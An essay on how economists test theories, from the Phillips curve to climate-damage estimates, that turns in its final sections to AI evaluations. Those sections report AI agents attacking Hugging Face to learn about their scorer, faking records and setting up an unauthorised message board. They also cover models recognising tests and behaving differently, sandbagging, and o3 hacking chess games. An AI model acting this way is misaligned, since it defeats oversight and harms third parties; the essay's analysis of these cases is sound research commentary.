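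Another set of experiments did start with a prediction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Sanfey and colleagues scanned people as they received fair offers of $4 or $5 and unfair ones of $1 or $2. Unfair offers produced more activity in the insula, which is associated with disgust, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with planning. The researchers could predict with some accuracy whether a person would reject a low offer by looking at which of the two regions was more active.

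Two other teams then used magnetic pulses to disrupt the prefrontal area. They expected people to accept low offers more often, and people did. The teams could not have learned where to aim the pulses from a record of accepted and rejected offers, however long. Camerer admits that the effects were small and the samples modest. An economist could add that taxes and price changes don't disrupt the prefrontal cortex, so the result supports an account of how people decide but doesn't yet improve the forecasts that economists usually make.

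Camerer's example of American tourists in London, who often look the wrong way before crossing the road, is closer to everyday behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer say the tourists may face a "subjective constraint", so that crossing only when no car is coming isn't among the strategies open to them. Psychologists would say they have a practised response that takes attention to override. Such mistakes become rarer with practice and more common when people are distracted, so Camerer expects tourists on the phone to make more of them. An economist could add practice and distraction to the constraint, but would have to learn about them from psychology or from accidents.

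### What have brain data added to forecasts?

Picchio distinguishes two claims that neuroeconomists might make. His *Weak Neuroeconomic Thesis* is that psychological and physiological data may be directly relevant to assessing an economic model. The *Strong Neuroeconomic Thesis* calls for something like reducing economics to psychology and neuroscience, and replacing its concepts with theirs. He thinks Gul and Pesendorfer sometimes target the strong thesis because their opponents seem to hold it, and that their arguments against it deserve consideration.

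Picchio supports the weak thesis with an analogy. Economists use facts about individual people and firms to assess models of a whole economy, as Friedman did when he criticised the Phillips curve, but they haven't replaced those models with models of individuals. Picchio thinks brain data could help assess models of individual choice in the same way. He thinks even someone who wants only correct predictions should welcome this, because such data may be essential for working out when a model will fail. He claims only to have removed an objection to the weak thesis, not to have proved it.

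Dana's case shows that eye-tracking data can matter in principle, but not how often such data do matter. To find that out, researchers have to test how much more accurate their forecasts become when they add bodily measurements to past choices and anything people can easily report.

Wang and colleagues (2006) ran a comparison of this sort using people's pupils, which widen under stress and during deception. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked a number. The sender earned most if the receiver's pick was one or two higher than the true number, depending on the round, and so had a reason to exaggerate. The experimenters could work out the true number substantially better from the message and the width of the sender's pupils than from the message alone. Measuring the pupils cost almost nothing and provided information that was missing from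 the sender's choice of message.

Shopping is closer to what economists usually forecast. Knutson and colleagues (2007) found that brain activity helped predict whether people would buy consumer goods, even after accounting for how much they said they liked each item and how far its price fell below what they said they would pay. Camerer calls the improvement modest. In the anthology he writes that biology had still produced few new predictions about choices, and that these concerned small effects on individuals. A company would have to weigh a gain of that size against the price of scanner time and what it could learn by selling the product in a few shops.

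## Has checking assumptions done better than track records in economics?

Brain scans and pupil measurements have so far improved economic forecasts only a little, but economists have been checking assumptions by simpler means for much longer. Their best-known success is Friedman's work on inflation and unemployment.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips compared British wage growth with unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Wages had tended to rise quickly when few people were out of work, and slowly or not at all when many were. Two American economists, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, drew a similar curve for price inflation in 1960 and called it a "menu of choice". It seemed that a government could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. The next few years fitted this pattern well, with American unemployment falling from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.6%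 in 1968 while inflation rose from about 1% to about 4%.

Friedman objected in his December 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. He argued that the trade-off lasts only as long as people fail to expect the inflation. He explained why in his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (Friedman, 1976). Suppose prices start rising by 5% a year when everyone expected them to stay the same. A furniture maker sees the price of furniture go up 5% and offers workers 3% more. Labour now costs the firm about 2% less relative to the price of furniture. The workers haven't yet noticed that everything else costs more, so they think they are 3% better off. The firm wants more workers and more people want the jobs, so unemployment falls. Once workers notice that prices have risen, they demand higher wages to make up for it, and employment goes back to where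 it was.

In symbols, with π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expect and u for unemployment:

π = πᵉ − b(u − u\*)

Here u\* is what Friedman called the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when people expect prices correctly. The number b is how much inflation rises when unemployment falls by one percentage point.

Suppose u\* is 5% and b is 1. If people always expect 2% inflation, the equation becomes π = 7 − u, which is an ordinary Phillips curve. Suppose instead that people expect inflation to be the same as last year, and that a government holds unemployment at 3% for three years before giving up.

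| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Actual inflation | Inflation on the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 6% | 0% |

The old curve is exactly right in the first two rows. After that, the government has to accept another two points of inflation each year to keep unemployment at 3%. By year 5 it is trying to bring inflation down, and both inflation and unemployment are higher than when it started. Friedman expected this to happen more slowly. He guessed the first effects of higher inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades.

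As long as expected inflation stays at 2%, the two theories make the same predictions, so data from such a period can't show which is right, just as a drive on flat roads can't reveal a fault that shows only on mountain roads. Their predictions diverged in the 1970s, when expected inflation rose in the United States. Inflation hit 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9% in 1975, a combination that became known as stagflation. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, call Friedman's forecast one of the greatest successes any macroeconomist has had in predicting data not used to build the theory.

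### Did Friedman break his own rule?

Picchio argues that Friedman got the Phillips curve right by looking under the hood. In 1967 the curve had the narrow predictive success that Friedman's 1953 essay asked for, but he attacked it for what it assumed about workers' beliefs. Picchio imagines a defender of the curve quoting the essay back at him. The defender could grant that people learn to expect inflation, but reply that assuming they don't works well enough for the curve's purpose. The defender could add that the curve is about inflation and unemployment, and that beliefs are a different class of phenomena. Picchio thinks that if Friedman had followed his own rule, he would have had to wait years for the curve to fail before criticizing it.

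Picchio turns this into a dilemma for economists today. Most of them want models of the whole economy to rest on an account of how individuals choose, largely because of what happened to the Phillips curve. But they can't justify this demand if the only relevant evidence about such a model is how well it predicts inflation, unemployment and other economy-wide figures.

Friedman saw no conflict. In his Nobel lecture he described this as a standard case of scientists giving up a hypothesis because experience contradicted it, and he referred his audience to his 1953 essay for the method. But he also said that he and a few others had doubted the Phillips curve from the outset, "primarily on theoretical rather than empirical grounds". Both statements can be true, because Friedman had his reason before the curve's predictions failed, and their failure then persuaded most economists.

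Someone defending the 1953 rule could point out that Friedman also had some evidence from performance. In the 1968 address he described how Brazil had cut its inflation from about 75% a year to about 45%. Unemployment rose sharply at first, because wages kept rising at a pace that suited the old inflation rate. If the Phillips curve were fixed, a country with 45% inflation should have had hardly any unemployment. So Friedman had seen the theory fail in another country. But an economist would need some idea of why it had failed there to think the case was relevant to the United States, where inflation was about 3%.

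### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), extended the argument to the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models contained numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists changed the policy in the model and kept those numbers the same. Lucas objected that the numbers describe decisions people made under the old policy, and that a new policy gives people reasons to decide differently. He thought the models were good at forecasting a few quarters ahead and would get better, but he held that this success was no evidence about the effects of an untried policy.

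He worked this out for the Phillips curve. Imagine sellers who can see the price of their own product but not yet the general level of prices. If their own price jumps, this may mean that more people want the product, which is a reason to make more of it. It may also mean that all prices are rising, which isn't. The share of a surprise that sensible sellers treat as special to them is:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

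where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, sellers treat 80% of a surprise as special to them, and unexpected inflation raises output a lot. A government might notice this and start creating surprises. If that pushes σ² up to 16, sellers treat only 20% of a surprise as special, and the same burst of inflation raises output a quarter as much as before. The government has worn out the relation by using it. Steady inflation that everybody expects doesn't raise output at all.

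A wrong assumption can also make economists underestimate a policy's effect. They had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms would treat it as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically available for one year and then unavailable for five. Firms would hurry to invest before it ended, and on his rough figures the effect would be about 4.5 times as large as the standard method predicted.

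Lucas's argument is close to Hausman's point about new uses but more specific, because it identifies which part of the model will change and why. It doesn't show how large the change will be in any actual case. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, collected the replies of the economists whose models Lucas had attacked, and several of them made this complaint. Stanley Fischer accepted the logic but said that its practical importance "should have been demonstrated rather than asserted". Alan Blinder looked for a change during the 1970s in how past inflation affected current inflation, and found no evidence of one. He blamed stagflation mostly on supply shocks, above all the rise in oil prices that began in October 1973. Lawrence Klein reported that a model of the kind Lucas criticised would produce rising inflation and unemployment together if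 he added a jump in food or fuel prices.

If Blinder and Klein were right, the stagflation of 1974 would have happened whether or not workers had learned to expect inflation, so it is weaker evidence for Friedman than Mankiw and Reis suggest. But oil can't be the whole explanation. In 1971, two years before the oil shock, American unemployment was about 6% and inflation was over 4%, compared with about 5% and a little over 1% in 1964.

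### Doubts about the success story

The Oxford economist James Forder disputes the usual history. In *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, he argues that economists almost never treated the Phillips curve as a menu of inflation and unemployment rates, and that no American or British government of the 1960s pursued inflation because of it. Many of the curves that economists estimated after Phillips already included price inflation, as Friedman mentioned in a footnote to the address. Forder thinks the address was really an argument for a steady rule for monetary policy. The passage on the Phillips curve is short and comes in the middle, and the conclusion doesn't mention it.

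Samuelson and Solow had also written that a period of low inflation might change people's expectations and shift the curve, although, as Mankiw and Reis point out, they treated this as a side issue. Picchio sets the historical dispute aside, because economists today regard the address as a model of good work whatever happened at the time. This is fair if the aim is to show that economists' practice conflicts with their official method. But anyone who wants to know how often checking assumptions helps needs to know what happened. If Forder is right, other people had also checked the assumption, so Friedman didn't overturn an established theory by checking something everybody else had ignored.

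The models that came after Friedman are a bigger problem for the success story. Lucas and his followers modelled individual choice, but they assumed *rational expectations*, meaning that people forecast as well as anyone could who knew the model. Franco Modigliani, another of Lucas's targets, doubted that many people know what money does. Klein wanted economists to survey households and firms about their expectations and build the answers into their models, so in this respect he was keener than Lucas to check what people actually expect. Many later models also treat the whole economy as a single household. Picchio, following Hoover, questions whether we can learn anything about how millions of people interact from an account of one imaginary person.

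Some of these models also made false predictions. Around the end of the twentieth century, the standard version of the Phillips curve assumed that firms change their prices only now and then, and look ahead when they do. Laurence Ball showed in 1994 that on this assumption a central bank that announces lower inflation should set off a boom, which almost never happens. Modellers got around the problem by assuming that firms also raise prices in line with past inflation, and by 2007 a model of this kind fitted four decades of American data reasonably well. Ball, Mankiw and Reis had warned in 2005 that such curves had weak foundations and would break down after a large shock or a change of policy. Mankiw and Reis report that the curve later shifted again.

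Friedman's version also failed to predict what happened after the financial crisis of 2008. American unemployment stayed above 8% for more than three years. According to the equation three sections back, inflation should have kept falling as long as unemployment was above the natural rate, but it didn't. One common explanation is that people had come to trust the central bank to keep inflation near 2%, so they kept expecting 2% whatever happened. If so, the assumption that Friedman attacked in 1967 had become roughly true again.

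### Markets full of ignorant traders

An economist who checks assumptions can also reject a theory that works. Textbooks have often explained competitive prices by assuming that traders know all about supply and demand. In 1956 Vernon Smith, then at Purdue University, began testing how markets behave when traders lack that knowledge, and published the results in 1962.

In his first test there were eleven buyers and eleven sellers, mostly students. Each buyer had a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller had a card with the least they could accept. The buyers' cards ran from $3.25 down to 75 cents in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers' cards covered the same range. At $2, six buyers would be willing to buy and six sellers to sell, so the theory predicts a price of $2 and six trades. None of the traders could work this out, because each saw only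 one card. They called out bids and offers until trading stopped, then started again with the same cards.

The average price was $1.80 in the first round and within three cents of $2 from the third round on. The typical gap between individual prices and $2 also shrank, from about 12% of the predicted price to under 4%. Smith and others later found similar results in many more markets of this kind, and he shared the Nobel Prize in 2002.

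Someone who had interviewed these traders beforehand would have found that the theory's assumption about knowledge was completely false, and might well have predicted that the theory would fail. The insides of a market still matter, though, because whether the prediction held depended much more on the trading rules than on what the traders knew at the start. Edward Chamberlin had run an earlier version at Harvard, with Smith as one of the students. Chamberlin's traders were just as ignorant, but they walked around the room haggling in pairs and had only one round. In 42 of his 46 markets, they made more trades than the theory predicts. Smith changed the rules so that everybody heard every bid and could learn from earlier rounds.

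Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) took this further with what they called zero-intelligence traders. They set up five computerised markets, each with six buyers and six sellers, and measured what share of the possible gains from trade the traders captured. Human traders captured about 98% on average. Gode and Sunder then replaced them with programs that named prices at random, with no memory, strategy or aim. When a budget rule stopped buyers from paying more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them, the programs captured about 99%. Without the rule, they captured 78% on average, and less than half in one market.

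Smith's cards show why a budget is enough. A buyer with a $3.25 card can bid anything up to that amount, so its random bids will often be high enough for some seller to accept. A buyer with a $1 card will rarely find a seller it can afford. So the most valuable trades tend to happen without anybody aiming for them. Mistakes also tend to be cheap. If the buyer with the $1.75 card gets a unit that should have gone to the buyer with the $2 card, the market loses 25 cents out of a possible $7.50.

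So for this prediction, wrongly assuming that traders maximise profit does no harm, just as Hausman's broken air conditioner does no harm in Alaska. But the prediction does depend on the assumption that traders don't knowingly trade at a loss. An economist could find out which assumption matters only by changing one part at a time and seeing what happened.

Gode and Sunder also reported that their budgeted programs' prices moved towards the theoretical price during each round. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) showed that this depended on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. They calculated the expected average price from the programs' bidding rules, then checked it with simulations. The average was close to the theoretical price when supply and demand were roughly mirror images of each other, as they are with Smith's cards, but it could be far from it in other markets.

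Suppose every seller has a cost of $50, every buyer would pay up to $100, and there are more sellers than buyers. The theory predicts a price of $50, because any seller left without a customer will undercut the rest. Sellers who name random prices don't undercut anyone on purpose. If buyers and sellers meet in pairs, and each pair names random prices until the bid is at least as high as the offer, the average price will be about $75, halfway between the two limits. The theory's price prediction therefore fails, but its prediction that the traders will capture all the gains from trade still holds, because every trade creates $50 of value at any price in this range. Cliff and Bruten found that prices did converge once they gave the trading programs a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins in response to recent bids and deals.

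Human traders can also fail in a new kind of market. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on experiments in which people traded a share that paid a random dividend after each of 15 or 30 rounds. In one common design the dividend averaged 24 cents, so with 15 rounds left a share was worth $3.60 on average, as all the traders knew. Yet in 14 of the 22 experiments the price rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. These traders could hope to resell their shares, whereas buyers of Smith's original units had no reason to care what anyone would pay later. This difference is obvious from the rules, but anyone relying on the earlier record would have missed it.

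### Climate damage, where nobody can run the road test

Smith could start another round in ten minutes. An economist who predicts how much global warming will cost in 2100 has to wait until 2100 to find out whether the prediction was right, and by then it will be too late to use the answer.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize, made the first numerical estimate of the economic cost of warming in 1991. He divided the American economy by how sensitive each part was to the climate. About 3% of output came from highly sensitive industries such as farming and forestry, and another 10% from moderately sensitive ones. He classed the remaining 87%, including nearly all manufacturing, trade, finance and government, as "negligibly affected". He estimated that 3°C of warming would cost about a quarter of 1% of national income. He raised this to about 1% to allow for what he couldn't measure,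 an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and his hunch was that the true figure was unlikely to be above 2%.

Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, attack the 87% figure. The only common feature they can find among these industries is that they operate indoors or underground, so they conclude that Nordhaus confused exposure to the climate with exposure to the weather. That is their interpretation, but it fits the examples Nordhaus gave of work in carefully controlled environments, which included surgery and microchip "clean rooms". They object that floods and fires damage factories, that people can't work in places too hot to live in, and that factories need power, food and raw materials from outside. By their count, 11 of the 18 studies behind the damage estimates in a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate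 Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, used Nordhaus's method.

They partly blame Friedman, suggesting that referees who had learned from him not to question assumptions would have let this one through. This is speculation, since they have no evidence of what any referee thought.

The assumption about indoor work can be checked now, unlike the damage in 2100. Solomon Hsiang (2010) compared hot and cool years in 28 countries in the Caribbean and Central America. Output outside farming fell by 2.4% for each extra degree, and farm output by only 0.1%. E. Somanathan and colleagues (2021) found that Indian factories produce about 2% less in a year that is one degree hotter. Cooling the workplace protected productivity, but workers still missed more days when it was hot. These results show that working indoors isn't enough to protect output from heat, though they come from poorer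 and hotter places than the United States and so don't prove that Nordhaus was wrong about his own country.

Economists reply that Nordhaus never hid the weakness of his first estimate, and that many newer studies don't sort industries. These studies look at how a country's total output has varied with temperature, so any effect on factories and offices is already in the data. Marshall Burke and colleagues did this in 2015 and predicted that unchecked warming would make average incomes 23% lower by 2100 than they would otherwise be. Keen and colleagues object that this method still applies a relation from the past to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced, and leaves out *tipping points*, where a part of the climate system such as an ice sheet changes abruptly or irreversibly. When they made similar objections to a 2021 study of tipping points by Simon Dietz and colleagues, Dietz's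 team replied that their estimates were informative even if probably a lower bound.

The best evidence for the economists' side comes from Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021). They tested how well 800 versions of the relation between temperature and output predicted years left out of the estimation. They found no clear effect of temperature on output in rich countries, or on output outside farming. But many of the versions predicted about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect, so the test couldn't show which version was right. Their estimates for 2100 also differed enormously. Among the best versions, those in which temperature affects the level of output mostly gave losses of 1% to 3%, while those in which it affects growth ranged from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Small differences in growth become huge by 2100 because growth compounds. After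 75 years, an economy that grows by 1% a year will be less than half the size of one that started equal and grows by 2%.

Recent estimates are higher on average than the early ones, but they haven't converged. The 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, which he built with Lint Barrage, estimates that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%, including about one percentage point for tipping points. The previous version's estimate was about 2%. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) used changes in global temperature, where earlier studies had used each country's own temperature, and estimated a loss of 12% for one degree of warming. Timothy Neal and colleagues (2025) found that accounting for weather in the rest of the world raised the predicted loss by 2100, under very high emissions, from about 11% to about 40%. A country with a bad harvest can usually import food, and past data include the benefit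 of those imports, but there may be nothing to import if harvests fail everywhere at once.

In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and colleagues published an estimate in *Nature* that received even more attention. They predicted that world income would be 19% lower by about 2050 than it would have been without further climate change. In 2025 other researchers checked the data and found that the figures for Uzbekistan were badly wrong. Leaving out that country cut the predicted loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%. The original team corrected the data, changed the method and got 17% for 2050, but *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. Critics found the fault by examining what went into the estimate, about 25 years before anyone could have compared the prediction with the outcome. At the start of 2026, serious estimates ranged from a few per cent of world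 output to well over a third, for different amounts of warming.

### When does a false assumption matter?

To defend their objection, Keen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. He separates assumptions that a factor is too small to matter, like air resistance on a steel ball dropped from a roof, from assumptions about where a theory applies. If an assumption of the second kind is false in some case, the theory can't be trusted there. Keen and colleagues put the 87% in the second group. Nordhaus could reply that it belongs in the first, since he called the effect on those industries negligible rather than zero. How the assumption is classified matters less than how the prediction changes when someone replaces it with a more accurate one.

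If 3°C of warming cut output in the industries that make up the 87% by just 2%, national income would fall by another 1.7%, and Nordhaus's first estimate would be about eight times as large. A small error in the assumption makes a large difference to the answer. Replacing people with programs that bid at random is a large error, but it hardly changed the gains from trade in Gode and Sunder's markets. It would, however, have ruined a prediction about prices in one of Cliff and Bruten's lopsided markets.

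How much an assumption matters also depends on how far conditions change. If farming is 3% of the economy, losing a tenth of the harvest reduces output by about 0.3%, because people can eat other things and import more. Losing the whole harvest would reduce it by far more than 3%. Nordhaus's method may be adequate for a small amount of warming and useless for 6°C, just as a Phillips curve with fixed expectations worked when inflation was low and steady and failed when it wasn't. An economist can often see where such a limit lies by asking what people would do differently beyond it, while a track record can show the limit only after an economy has passed it.

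## Does the argument apply to evidence about an AI system's aims?

AI developers also have to predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tried. Before releasing a system, they run *evaluations*, which are tasks and conversations designed to show what it can do and how it behaves. After release, or *deployment*, people use it for work that no evaluation covered. If training has given the system an aim that its developers didn't intend, the evaluations may not have revealed it.

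### From cars to AI systems

In the AI version of Hausman's example, the buyer is a developer or regulator who wants to know whether a system has a certain aim, such as being honest with its users. The road test is the system's behaviour in evaluations, and the mountain road is its deployment. The engine is the system's internals, which consist of its *weights* (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the other numbers it computes from them while running. Anyone who says that evaluations are the only evidence about a system's aims makes the same claim about AI that Friedman made about theories.

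In the blog series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mullins (2020) applied Hausman's essay to machine learning, in which programs learn rules from data. Mullins thought the argument would make sense to anyone who has wondered how a model will handle inputs unlike the ones it learned from. One example is the choice between a polynomial formula and a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same answer.

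Suppose a program learns to predict house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres, and produces the formula 3,000a − 5a² dollars, where a is the area. The formula gives $250,000 for a home of 100 square metres and $400,000 for one of 200. A decision tree might do equally well on homes of these sizes. But for a mansion of 600 square metres, the formula gives a price of $0, while the tree predicts the average price of the largest homes in the data, which is too low but not absurd. Anyone who reads the formula can find this error before seeing the price of a real mansion.

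A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no short formula to read. Mullins was also concerned with whether a model's predictions are accurate. A developer who asks about an AI system's aims has a further difficulty, because different aims can lead to the same behaviour.

### Different aims, same behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to act in ways that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from behaviour what reward that behaviour maximises. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation.

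Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions a given policy maximises. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy then does equally well. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell dealt with such useless answers by looking for a reward that clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This preference is sensible, but the behaviour doesn't require it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They resolve the problem for agents that also get a bonus for varying their actions, since how often such an agent picks an action shows how much it values that action.

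The ambiguity gets worse if the agent may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π, not the planner p or the reward R behind it. Any reward fits, because the planner might be one that produces π whatever the reward is. And if p and R fit, so do −p and −R, where −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. If Ann always buys tea, she may like tea and choose what she likes, or hate tea and choose what she hates.

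The second account is only slightly more complex than the first, so we can't reject it as needlessly complicated, as we normally would. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and the second account needs little more than two extra minus signs. Some of the simplest accounts are even stranger. In one, Ann wants nothing and just buys tea. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of somebody's wishes, habits and biases would be longer than these. Their results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. To choose the sensible account, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how rational they are, because their behaviour alone can't show it.

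However, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. This is the complete road test that Hausman said would make opening the hood pointless. All their accounts of Ann predict the same purchases, so a shopkeeper doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to buy Ann a present or make her better at getting what she wants. If she does get better at it, one account predicts that she will keep buying tea and the other that she will stop. A developer who makes an AI system more capable could face the same uncertainty.

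Looking inside may not resolve this kind of ambiguity either. A program that gives each option a score and picks the highest behaves exactly like one that gives each option a penalty and picks the lowest, and engineers choose between these designs for convenience. A researcher who finds the numbers still has to work out what they represent.

Hausman's argument has more force when accounts agree about the behaviour seen so far but disagree about later behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) compares several ideas about what might motivate powerful AI systems. A system might pursue reward for its own sake. It might have a collection of habits that training rewarded, each triggered by certain situations. Or it might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and behave well in training because that helps it reach the goal later. Each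 motivation would produce behaviour that scores well in training, so scoring well doesn't show which one a system has, although they could lead to very different behaviour once the rewards stop.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Suppose a system with a bad aim behaves well whenever it recognises a test. AI researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The system would pass those tests as often as one with a good aim, so passing them is no evidence of which aim it has. In the same way, ordinary trips can't reveal a car fault that shows only on mountain roads.

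In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Nolan's source was the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model. In 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research found this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Researchers often look for signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it there.

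The tests would still be worth running if the system recognised 41.1% of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has a bad aim, and that with this aim it would fail 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and pass all the others. A system with the bad aim would then have about a 0.2% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a clean record would almost rule out that aim. But if it recognised 99% of the tests, it would pass all 100 about 90% of the time, and a clean record would lower the chance of a bad aim only from 20% to 18%.

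This calculation assumes that a bad aim is as likely to show in the unrecognised tests as in real work. That may be wrong, because a model may fail to recognise a test that looks like an everyday request, and everyday requests may give a system with a bad aim no reason to misbehave.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think talk of awareness goes too far. They discuss a study in which models judged whether transcripts came from evaluations, and did so more accurately than chance. They object that sorting transcripts isn't the same as knowing that one is being tested. An image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

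They are right that the study didn't show this. But a test can mislead even if the thing being tested knows nothing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, which supports the case for better road tests. Likewise, the important question about an AI system is whether it behaves differently in tests and in deployment, whatever we call the cause.

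OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this can be to judge. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, calls it the company's most aligned model, meaning the one whose behaviour best matches what people intend. It describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the conclusion, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. We would expect the same improvement whether Astra had better aims or had become better at recognising tests.

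OpenAI has accepted part of this point. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret that lack alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

The test that Astra passed was a response to a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An *agent* here is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. The agents might have been looking for answers to the test or for information about how it was scored. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*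 (2026) that the main motive seemed to be to learn about the scoring.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used other AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labelling agents marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' work, so at least 86 received both labels. When the labelling agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

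The agents' actions also support METR's conclusion. Within hours of setting up an unauthorised message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and could have got full marks by submitting them. They kept going because they mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their task could not be solved as intended. They had little reason to attack another company if they wanted only the answers, but they did have a reason if they wanted to fool a strict scorer.

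To draw this inference, we need to know what the agents falsely believed as well as what they did, just as we need to know that a diner mistook mushroom soup for tomato. METR found the false belief in the agents' written reasoning. Because that reasoning is text, it is behavioural evidence rather than evidence from the weights, but we can learn more from it than from the final action. It is more like the private letters of Friedman's steel cartel than Lester's questionnaires, because the agents wrote it while working and seemed not to expect the scorer to read it.

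A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. In research that Summerfield and colleagues describe, hints often changed models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the models mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. METR found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks but very little about hiding from humans, though it acknowledged that its searches could have missed stronger examples.

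METR acknowledged other weaknesses. It had no time to check the motive labels in detail, and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, had also supplied about 5% of the attackers, and it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked a record of what they did, although all the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. So there is strong evidence that nearly all these agents were interested in the scoring, but weaker evidence that it mattered most to them.

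What the same model would do elsewhere is least certain. METR couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, the investigators could have told new agents in a sealed environment that nobody would check how they got their answers. If the agents then submitted the answers and stopped, that would have been good evidence for METR's account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such investigations to examine how training had produced the motives, but this was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI.

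### When does bad behaviour reveal a bad aim?

A year before the attack, Summerfield and colleagues wrote that researchers were too quick to infer bad aims from bad behaviour. They were assessing claims that AI systems *scheme*, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue aims their developers don't want. They compared the research behind these claims to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took it as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting him. Nobody had first worked out how often impressive combinations would turn up by chance.

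Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. We would expect this from a model that hides its abilities, but also from one that follows instructions. In another experiment, models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, which they accept as hacking. But under the study's definition, unexpected moves could also count as hacking, and some of those may only have been bad moves.

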